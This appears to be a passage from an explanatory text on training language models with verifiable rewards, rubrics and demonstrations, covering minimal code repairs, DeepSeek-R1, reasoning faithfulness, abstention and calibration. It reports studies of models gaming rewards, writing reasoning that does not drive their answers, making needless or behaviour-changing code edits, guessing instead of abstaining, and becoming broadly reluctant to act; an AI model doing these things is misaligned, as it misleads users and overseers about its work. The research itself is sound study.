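The GPT-5.4 rewrite of the off-by-one error comes from a study that Zhu and colleagues published in September 2026. They started with 400 correct Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each, for example by changing `<` to `<=` or shifting an index by one. Undoing the planted change is a known minimal repair, and in half the tasks it means editing a single token. They measured how far a model's repair goes beyond that:

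$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

$C$ is the faulty program, $G$ the minimal repair and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d$ between two programs is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. If a function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one, $d(G,C)$ is 0.01. If the model replaces the same token and adds 50 more, $d(M,C)$ is 51/150, or 0.34, so its excess, $d(M,C) - d(G,C)$, is 0.33.

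To check whether the formula measures something programmers care about, the researchers showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs, without saying which model wrote them or how they had scored. When most of the developers found one repair easier to review, it had the lower excess in 94.8 percent of cases, compared with 96.9 percent when they judged faithfulness to the original code. In a manual check of 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits and another 17 were legitimate alternative fixes, so a large excess isn't always a fault.

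The most excessive repairs all passed the tests, but 64 percent of them added defensive code such as extra input validation, and 63 percent replaced the way the function processed its data. More worryingly, 35 percent changed the function's outputs or side effects.

A single added instruction reduced much of the problem. Zhu and colleagues first asked the models to fix and complete the function, then repeated the request with the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, the excess almost halved, from 0.299 to 0.159. Training had evidently left these models able to make smaller repairs, though they didn't do so by default.

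An instruction doesn't always work, though. The prompt in the PreciseCoder experiments included the instruction "Make minimal edits", but the 4-billion-parameter model trained to pass tests still edited nearly 14 lines to fix single-line bugs.

### A check that teaches better than examples

Zhu and colleagues also compared ways to train the habit into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For SFT, they used 4,141 programs with planted bugs, each paired with its minimal repair. For reinforcement learning, they gave a failed repair a reward of −0.2 and a passing one

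$$r(M) = 0.1 - E(M)$$

so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored even lower than a broken one. They tested each model on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on 20 unfamiliar kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max`.

| Training | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, unfamiliar bugs | Excess edit, unfamiliar bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on minimal repairs | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 |
| SFT on the model's own smallest working repairs | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 |
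| Reinforcement learning with the edit penalty | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 |

The model trained on minimal repairs did very well on familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the unfamiliar ones. Its low excess on unfamiliar bugs is not very reassuring, because the figure covers only the repairs that worked. Its score on general programming problems also fell from 32.6 to 17.7 percent. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept its pass rate on unfamiliar bugs, made small edits, and remained about as good at general programming. In a later test on real Java bugs, it still made smaller edits than the untrained model and solved about as many, although both solved few.

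These results are a serious objection to the idea that models need human examples to learn the norms of a craft. Once someone has described a habit and found a way to measure it, a developer can add that measure to the reward. The policy then learns from its own attempts, including its failures, and in this case it learned the habit better than by copying.

The comparison counts less against human demonstrations than it appears to, because no human wrote the demonstrations it used. A program produced each "repair" by undoing a planted change, so the SFT model could score well by learning to reverse a short list of known changes. People repair a much wider variety of bugs. The SFT baseline in the PreciseCoder experiments was trained on the models' own successful attempts, so it didn't use human demonstrations either. Neither study shows how a model trained on thousands of real programmers'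 repairs would have done, or how well SFT generalizes in other settings.

The reward does contain a demonstration, because calculating $E(M)$ requires the minimal repair $G$, but $G$ affects only how passing attempts compare with failing ones. All the attempts in a group start from the same faulty program, so $d(G,C)$ is the same for each of them. It cancels out when the algorithm compares two passing attempts, leaving only the size of each edit. The size penalty in the PreciseCoder comparison uses no reference. For this norm, the human contribution was the knowledge that reviewers want small changes, which can be stated in one sentence.

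### Beyond the size of an edit

Edit size is an unusually favorable case because a short formula measures it, developers agree with the formula more than 90% of the time, and a policy can improve its score without passing fewer tests. Other norms may lack one or more of these advantages.

Some of these norms are just as easy to check. Three of the four passing submissions in METR's first study had formatting or typing problems, many of which existing tools can detect in seconds. Tools can also measure how much of the code a set of tests runs. If models break these norms, the most likely reason is that nobody included the check in the reward or told the model to run it.

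Readability is harder to reward. Zhu and colleagues added a standard measure of code complexity, which counts things like branches and nesting, to their reward. The measure agreed with the developers about which repair was easier to review in only 73 percent of cases. Training with it gave worse results even on that measure, with an added complexity of 0.769, compared with 0.185 when the reward covered only correctness and edit size. The researchers suspect that the measure is too coarse for small repairs. A numerical measure of a norm is therefore useful as a reward only if it guides the policy toward better work.

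Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested measurable norms more broadly in *Merged, Not Measured*, a study of 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make open-source programs faster or less wasteful. They formed 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same project. A language model, Claude Opus, read both changes without being told the outcome and chose the one it would merge. It picked the merged change in 33 pairs. Simple measurements predicted the outcome much less well. The merged change was the smaller one in only 23 pairs, and it deleted a larger share of the lines it touched in 24.

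The judge often objected that the rejected change added machinery, such as a new cache or helper module, that the problem didn't require. The researchers had tried to capture this with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a change created a new file of production code, but the labels hardly distinguished the two groups. In one case, GitHub's Copilot agent added a service that stored a user's name and email to avoid repeated lookups. Its test confirmed that the stored value worked. The maintainer closed the request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had caching built in, an objection that requires knowing the project.

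The 33 out of 40 may overstate the judge's ability. It could have seen these public projects in its training data, and some merged changes include improvements that reviewers had asked for. If the result holds up, it shows that reviewers respond to qualities that are hard to reduce to a count, and that a model can recognize some of them. A developer could use such a judge as part of the reward, a possibility that METR raised in 2025, or train a discriminator on human repairs to do a similar job. Either would extend the argument for checks well beyond edit size, but a policy might learn to exploit the resulting reward.

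### What a merge misses

Whether a change was merged or rejected doesn't reliably show whether it followed good practice, because maintainers often leave little evidence that they examined it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4 percent of pull requests by agents have no record of human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 pull requests by agents that their outcomes alone are a poor measure of an agent's performance.

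In Qi and colleagues' data, 61 percent of rejections had no stated reason. Whether maintainers accepted a change depended heavily on the project. Projects that had merged at most 40 percent of earlier agent requests accepted 33 percent of the new changes, while those that had merged over 90 percent accepted 84 percent. A policy trained to predict merges could therefore learn much more about which projects welcome agents than about good code.

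Approved changes also don't always work. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes and measured the program's performance before and after. Eighteen delivered the improvement described, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also altered what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover, and their descriptions didn't mention this. One replaced a step-by-step search with a faster method that could no longer find some stored entries. The researchers chose changes that were practical to rerun, which favored small ones whose gains disappear easily, so the failure rate may be lower among other changes.

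The tests that came with these changes were little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed on it too, so they couldn't show whether the change had improved anything. Reviewers could also miss basic faults. The owner of an audio project merged a 19-line change four minutes after opening it with an agent. The change was supposed to store the result of a calculation for reuse, but the code never recorded which audio the result belonged to, so the program kept recalculating it.

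Developers who use merged changes as demonstrations will therefore teach some ineffective optimizations along with the projects' conventions. Timing the program before and after each change would filter out many of these optimizations, but it would not have revealed that the project already had a cache.

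## Style and variety in writing and reasoning

A reviewer can tell that a repair is too large from that repair alone. Some faults in prose, such as clumsy sentences or stiff dialogue, also show in a single piece. But a story that opens with a storm and a creaking door may be perfectly good, and only someone who reads fifty stories by the same model will notice that half of them open that way.

The *style* of a single text is how it expresses its content, including its word choice, tone and order. A model's style also includes how often each of these styles appears across everything it writes. Training can improve the style of individual texts while making the overall mix of styles worse.

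### Measuring variety

*Entropy*, the formula $H(p)$ given earlier for the average information in a pass/fail result, also measures how unpredictable a feature is. Suppose half of a model's stories are ominous, compared with a tenth of people's. If $p$ is the share of ominous stories, the model's entropy is 1 bit and people's is about 0.47 bits, so the model's stories are more varied on this feature. A second model that made nine stories in ten ominous would have the same entropy as people, because entropy measures how evenly writers spread their work over the options, but not which options they favor.

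*Total variation distance* compares two distributions directly:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |P(s)-Q(s)|$$

Here $P(s)$ and $Q(s)$ are the shares of stories with mood $s$ (ominous or not) in the two collections. Between the first model and people, the distance is ½(|0.5 − 0.1| + |0.5 − 0.9|) = 0.4. To match people's proportions, an editor would have to change the mood of 40 percent of the model's stories. For the second model, the distance is 0.8. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

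A single story is weak evidence of such a difference. If a story is equally likely to come from a person or the first model, a reader who guesses "model" whenever the story is ominous will be right 70 percent of the time. With 20 stories from the same source, a reader who guesses "model" when six or more are ominous will be right about 98 percent of the time.

Both measures depend on which feature the researcher chooses. Two collections could contain the same share of ominous stories even if every hero in one of them has the same name. The proportions in human-written stories are a useful baseline when the request leaves the mood open, but they are not always the right target, since someone who asks for a ghost story wants it to be ominous.

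### Preferences as a cause of sameness

Models' stories become more alike during post-training, but verifiers may not be the main reason. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of model-written fiction, reviews earlier work on the problem. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF left outputs less varied than SFT did. Zhang and colleagues blame annotators' consistent preference for familiar text. Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

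An annotator who prefers the more familiar of two stories may be making a sensible choice each time. But the annotator sees only two stories, and training turns thousands of such choices into a general tendency toward the familiar. Involving people in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's writing will be as varied as theirs. That depends on whether people supply examples or judgments, and on how many texts they see at once.

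### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The effects of verifiers are easier to see in reasoning, because DeepSeek once trained a large model with almost nothing else. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. The team skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

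The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned in text that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its pretraining data was mostly in those two languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward whichever language the model reasoned in.

DeepSeek then built R1, a version meant for users. The researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same style. People then checked the results. These few thousand examples reflected human preferences about how reasoning should read, though no person had worked out the solutions.

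Guo and colleagues also chose to have R1 reason in the first person. R1 often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The researchers warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects their design choices rather than humanlike intelligence.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Preferred answers, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
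|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Pretrained model after SFT on the readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Final R1, after further SFT and reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The drop from 77.9 to 59.0 percent may not be due to more readable reasoning, because the second model started from the same pretrained model as R1-Zero and had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference, while the scores for following instructions and for preferred answers held up. None of these benchmarks measures how readable the reasoning is, and on AlpacaEval the judge saw only the final summary.

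To keep R1 from mixing languages, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. If a tenth of the words were in the wrong language, this reward was 0.9 instead of 1.

They tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had also learned from the readable examples. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly worse, though the test covered only one fairly small model. The more important result may be that the model learned consistent language by imitating the examples but gradually lost it when trained on checks, unless the reward also covered consistency.

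R1-Zero dates from January 2025, and its most obvious faults are a poor guide to current models. Language mixing, for example, is easy to measure, so developers can penalize it. Research since then has examined a fault that is harder to see: readable reasoning may have little to do with the answer that follows it.

### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures of this. The first, *causal importance of reasoning*, tests whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and record the probability $p_k$ that the model then gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full reasoning:

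$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities. It is zero if they are equal and at most 1 bit. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout the reasoning, the score is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 afterwards, the score is about 0.27.

The second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning*, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from the reasoning, once with the original question and once without. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

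Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

This seems to be because the models didn't need written reasoning for many of these tasks. On tasks where both scores ended up low, models trained to reason were about 5 points less accurate on average than models trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one score was high, they were 18 points more accurate. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, RLVR raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent. Checking the answer can therefore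 improve the reasoning when the model needs good reasoning to get the answer right, but it does nothing to preserve reasoning the model can do without.

Training on a few examples before RLVR made a large difference. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain solutions as a teacher would, then trained the Qwen model on the explanations but not the answers. The table gives approximate scores after RLVR.

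| Examples used for SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy reached only about 30 percent without examples and roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. Here RLVR strengthened what the examples had taught, whereas in the DeepSeek experiment it weakened the habit of using one language. The results probably differed because writing out intermediate steps helped the model pass the check, while sticking to one language didn't. The examples came from a model, so the experiment shows the value of clear explanations rather than of specifically human ones.

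Yu and colleagues also raised both scores without examples, by adding either score to the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. The scores still improved when the researchers removed passages that merely repeated the question, an obvious way to inflate the scores. But the reasoning used less varied language than it did after SFT. The added rewards preserved the two qualities they measured, but the examples had also passed on varied wording, which neither score measured.

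### What happened to GPT-5.2's prose?

At a developer event in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with the older GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

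Altman's statement is about priorities and does not prove that rewards for code damage prose, though people sometimes read it that way. OpenAI may have collected fewer examples of good writing, given less weight to writing in preference training, or tested prose less carefully before release. Rewards for code may also have changed the model's prose directly. If the cause was neglect rather than the rewards themselves, OpenAI could keep its coding rewards and spend more effort on writing. Altman seemed to expect something like this, since he hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5 and said that even models built for coding should write well.

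The evidence on later models is thin. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI's April launch announcement, opens with coding, research, data analysis, documents and spreadsheets, so OpenAI's priorities appear not to have changed much. In November, the startup investor Y Combinator invited proposals for models that write better. In the invitation, quoted in Fogarty's *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (2026), it asserted that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025 and that the rewards that improve code "actively flatten voice and style". Y Combinator was describing a business opportunity and gave no data for this proposed mechanism.

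Fogarty also mentions a count of the word "I'd" in answers to the same 1,500 prompts by four versions of ChatGPT. The share of answers containing it rose sharply over time, which is evidence of a change in style across many texts but doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

A fair test would compare one model's prose just before and just after training on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's results come close to this comparison. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AlpacaEval score from 50.1 to 55.8 and lowered the score on a similar benchmark, ArenaHard, from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that this stage had little effect on how well users would like the answers. This is limited evidence against the idea that rewards for reasoning inevitably ruin prose, because the benchmarks score whole answers one at a time and could miss both a duller voice and a loss of variety.

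### Replacing the verifier with a list of criteria

If neglect is the problem, developers need some way to reward good writing. In early 2025, DeepSeek had no reliable reward for it, so it relied on human-annotated examples followed by only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained for longer against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell.

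A *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading an output, offers something between a pass/fail check and an overall impression. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. A second model, the judge, then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

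$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for those about avoiding a known pitfall. With a single criterion, such as matching the right answer, this is ordinary RLVR.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that total 5.3. An answer that gives the right dose but neither explains the caution nor warns of the risk loses 0.7 for the first omission and 0.9 for the second, so it scores 3.7/5.3,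 or about 0.70.

In a second version, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this version with other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
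|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Copying expert answers did worst on HealthBench, but the comparison favors rubric training because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and an expert's answer may omit points that a rubric would reward. However, rubric training also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7 percent relative to training on a judge's overall rating, so its benefits aren't limited to tests graded with rubrics.

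### Are these rubrics demonstrations in disguise?

A rubric written from an expert's answer does carry over some of what the expert knew, without requiring the policy to copy the expert's wording. For example, a policy that used only the formula would give a dose of 780 units, and the criterion corrects this to the recommended 150.

But much of a rubric's content may come from elsewhere. Another question in the dataset asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The reference answer is one sentence, but the rubric has seven criteria, including an explanation of polarity and a warning against treating the acid as an ionic compound. The question and the rubric-writing model's own knowledge must have supplied most of these criteria. The scores also suggest this. Rubrics written without a reference answer improved on the judge's overall rating by 8.1 points, and including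 the reference added another 3.9. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without references, the score was 34.2 percent, close to the best result.

A rubric partly restates a demonstration as criteria and partly states general standards. It keeps only the parts of the demonstration that its writer notices and can phrase as criteria. An expert's answer might also reassure a frightened patient through the order in which it presents the facts. If no criterion covers that order, the policy gets no reward for it, whereas SFT would train the policy on it along with the rest of the answer.

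Rubrics also specify what an answer should include better than what it should leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2 percent of the study's own criteria reward the presence of something and only 8.6 percent reward its absence. For HealthBench, the figures are 76.1 and 22.5 percent. A policy trained on such criteria can usually raise its score by making another point, so they are a poor way to teach restraint. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. They suggest that useful ones are hard to write because the writer must foresee how the model will go wrong.

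### Why scoring texts one by one can't set their proportions

Even a perfect rubric for single stories would not measure variety across a collection. A judge who reads one good story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias can't know that the model has written hundreds like it. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), whose title refers to this kind of repetition, studies how little model-written stories vary.

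However good the judge is, no fixed pair of scores for ominous and other stories makes writing one ominous story in ten the single best policy. If each story gets a fixed score, the policy's expected reward is the average score of its stories. Suppose ominous stories score 0.8 on average and other stories 0.7. The model that makes half its stories ominous earns 0.75. It would earn only 0.71 if it made one in ten ominous, as people do, and 0.8 if it made all of them ominous. A criterion against ominous stories could reverse the order, but then the best policy would never write one. If the two kinds score the same, every mixture earns the same reward, as with the two passing repairs.

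A KL penalty does respond to proportions, but it pulls the policy toward the reference model's mixture, which may already differ from people's. Developers could instead score stories in batches and subtract from each batch's score the total variation distance between its proportions and people's. Someone would still have to decide which features to count and find out how common they are in human writing. Finding out how common they are requires a large collection of human work, since an expert who can say what makes a story good probably can't say what fraction of stories should be ominous. A discriminator trained on such a collection, as in Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment, could also find features that nobody had thought to count.

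## Judgment: knowing when not to answer or act

*Judgment* is deciding well what a case calls for when no rule settles it. Some cases call for no answer or no action, even if the model could write a polished answer. For example, a user might pose a math problem that lacks a necessary number, ask for a repair to a program that already works, or ask about a rare drug when the model can produce an answer but is unlikely to be right.

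Whether a model should turn down a math problem is a matter of judgment, while how curtly or warmly it does so is a matter of style. A rule such as "don't answer if information is missing" helps only a little, because most requests leave something out and the model still has to decide whether the gap matters. Ryle described the same problem in chess, where a player can know many maxims and still apply them badly.

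Anyone can find that the math problem lacks a number by reading it carefully, or that the program works by testing it. But the right response to the drug question depends on who is answering, since a pharmacist should answer it and someone who half remembers the drug's name should not.

### Why a pass/fail reward favors guessing

Under a pass/fail reward, an answer with a 10 percent chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.1 and "I don't know" receives 0, so even a guess that is probably wrong is rewarded more than abstaining.

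When a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same reward, GRPO favors guessing over abstaining. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four abstentions and four guesses, one of them right. The right guess has an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other attempts has about −0.38. The advantages sum to about +1.5 for the guesses and −1.5 for the abstentions. If no guess is right, every advantage is zero, so an abstention never has a positive advantage.

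A developer can change the incentive by charging for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried several values of $a$ on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". As $a$ rose from −0.5 to −0.25, 0 and 0.3, a 2-billion-parameter model abstained on 0, 7, 78 and 100 percent of questions. Never abstaining at −0.5 makes sense, because the threshold is then 25 percent, which a random pick among four options already reaches. Always abstaining at 0.3 looks like poor judgment, because the untrained model got 47 percent of the questions right and could probably answer some of them reliably enough to clear the 65 percent threshold. A 4-billion-parameter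 model did better at 0.3. Its wrong answers fell from 27 to 10 percent, though its right answers also fell, from 65 to 48 percent. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

On open-ended math problems, the smaller model initially almost never abstained, so the reward had little abstention to reinforce. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 percent of the answers. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39 percent of problems. The random replacements made abstaining common enough for the reward to reinforce, but they couldn't have taught the model when to abstain.

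### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary pass/fail training affects abstention. They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit competition problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. With "starting with 1" deleted, the numbers could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

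Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Even so, training on answerable problems alone cut refusal rates by more than 80 percent in some cases. One model's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows results after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

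| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems (%) | Refused, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy, answerable school math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The smallest model barely recovered until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the mixture. The other models' math results are convincing because those models refused unanswerable problems and still solved most of the answerable ones. The factual results are harder to interpret because Song and colleagues didn't test the models on answerable factual questions. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100 percent.

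The reward mostly teaches models to notice when a problem is missing information. That is narrower than recognizing the limits of their own knowledge, which is what the paper concludes they learned. The training gives them little reason to admit that a complete problem is beyond them, because "I don't know" earns nothing on an answerable problem, however hard it is. A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would do best to abstain only when its chance of solving an answerable one was below about 11 percent.

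Tests on more models found similar results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24 percent on average. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions and with 83 people. The reasoning models had a much larger gap between answering and abstaining than the ordinary versions, and they abstained less reliably than the people did. They usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards, since one of the six reasoning models learned by copying DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All six were also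 fairly small open models.

### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

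$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, so the average reward is always highest when the policy states its confidence honestly. With a 10 percent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.01 for stating 10 percent and −0.63 for stating 90 percent. The first term rewards better answers, so the policy has no reason to give an answer it knows is wrong just to state its confidence accurately.

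Some scoring rules lack this last property. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 10 percent chance of being right earns about −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured *calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

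| Training | Accuracy, trained task (%) | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other datasets (%) | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Pass/fail training reduced calibration error on the trained task, because the model gave more right answers, but made calibration worse on the other datasets. Training with the Brier score improved calibration on both the trained task and the other datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Just asking the pass/fail model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced calibration error on the trained task only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

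A model can have low calibration error without having good judgment. If it was right 62 percent of the time and always stated 62 percent confidence, its error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The figure was 50 percent after pass/fail training, no better than chance, and 69 percent with the Brier score. This improvement still left many wrong answers with more confidence than right ones.

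### Repairing what is already fixed

Coding agents face a similar decision when a bug report is out of date. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 real issues in open-source projects. They applied the correct fix, then gave the agent the original report. The agent was supposed to leave the code alone, though it could still add tests or comments. The five models they tested, which now have successors, made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

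Many of these agents had noticed that the bug was gone. When prompted to reproduce the problem and then fix it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was already fixed in 79.5 percent of cases but left the code alone in only 65.5 percent. Adding an instruction to make no changes if the problem was absent hardly affected recognition, at 81 percent, but raised the share left alone to 80.5 percent. More reasoning effort made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. They didn't compare models before and after such training, but Zhan and colleagues found that test-only training makes models change more programs that are already correct, which supports the idea.

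The better prompt didn't improve the agents' judgment. The researchers also prepared 150 tasks in which an earlier repair had failed, so the code still needed work.

| Model and prompt | Fixed code left alone (%) | Faulty code left alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to abstain or fix | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5 | 77.3 |
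| GPT-5.4 mini, told to abstain or fix | 88.5 | 93.6 |

An agent with good judgment would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second, but the prompt raised both figures. The faulty programs came from harder tasks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the prompt seems to have made the agents more reluctant to act in general. A developer who rewarded abstention without including cases that need action could easily train the same reluctance into a model.

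### Copying an answer without the knowledge behind it

People close stale bug reports and admit ignorance, so their examples can show judgment, but they may also teach a model to guess. Suppose an annotator who knows the answer, or has looked it up, answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". If the model has no such knowledge, training on the answer may teach it to produce a confident place name whenever it meets a question of this form.

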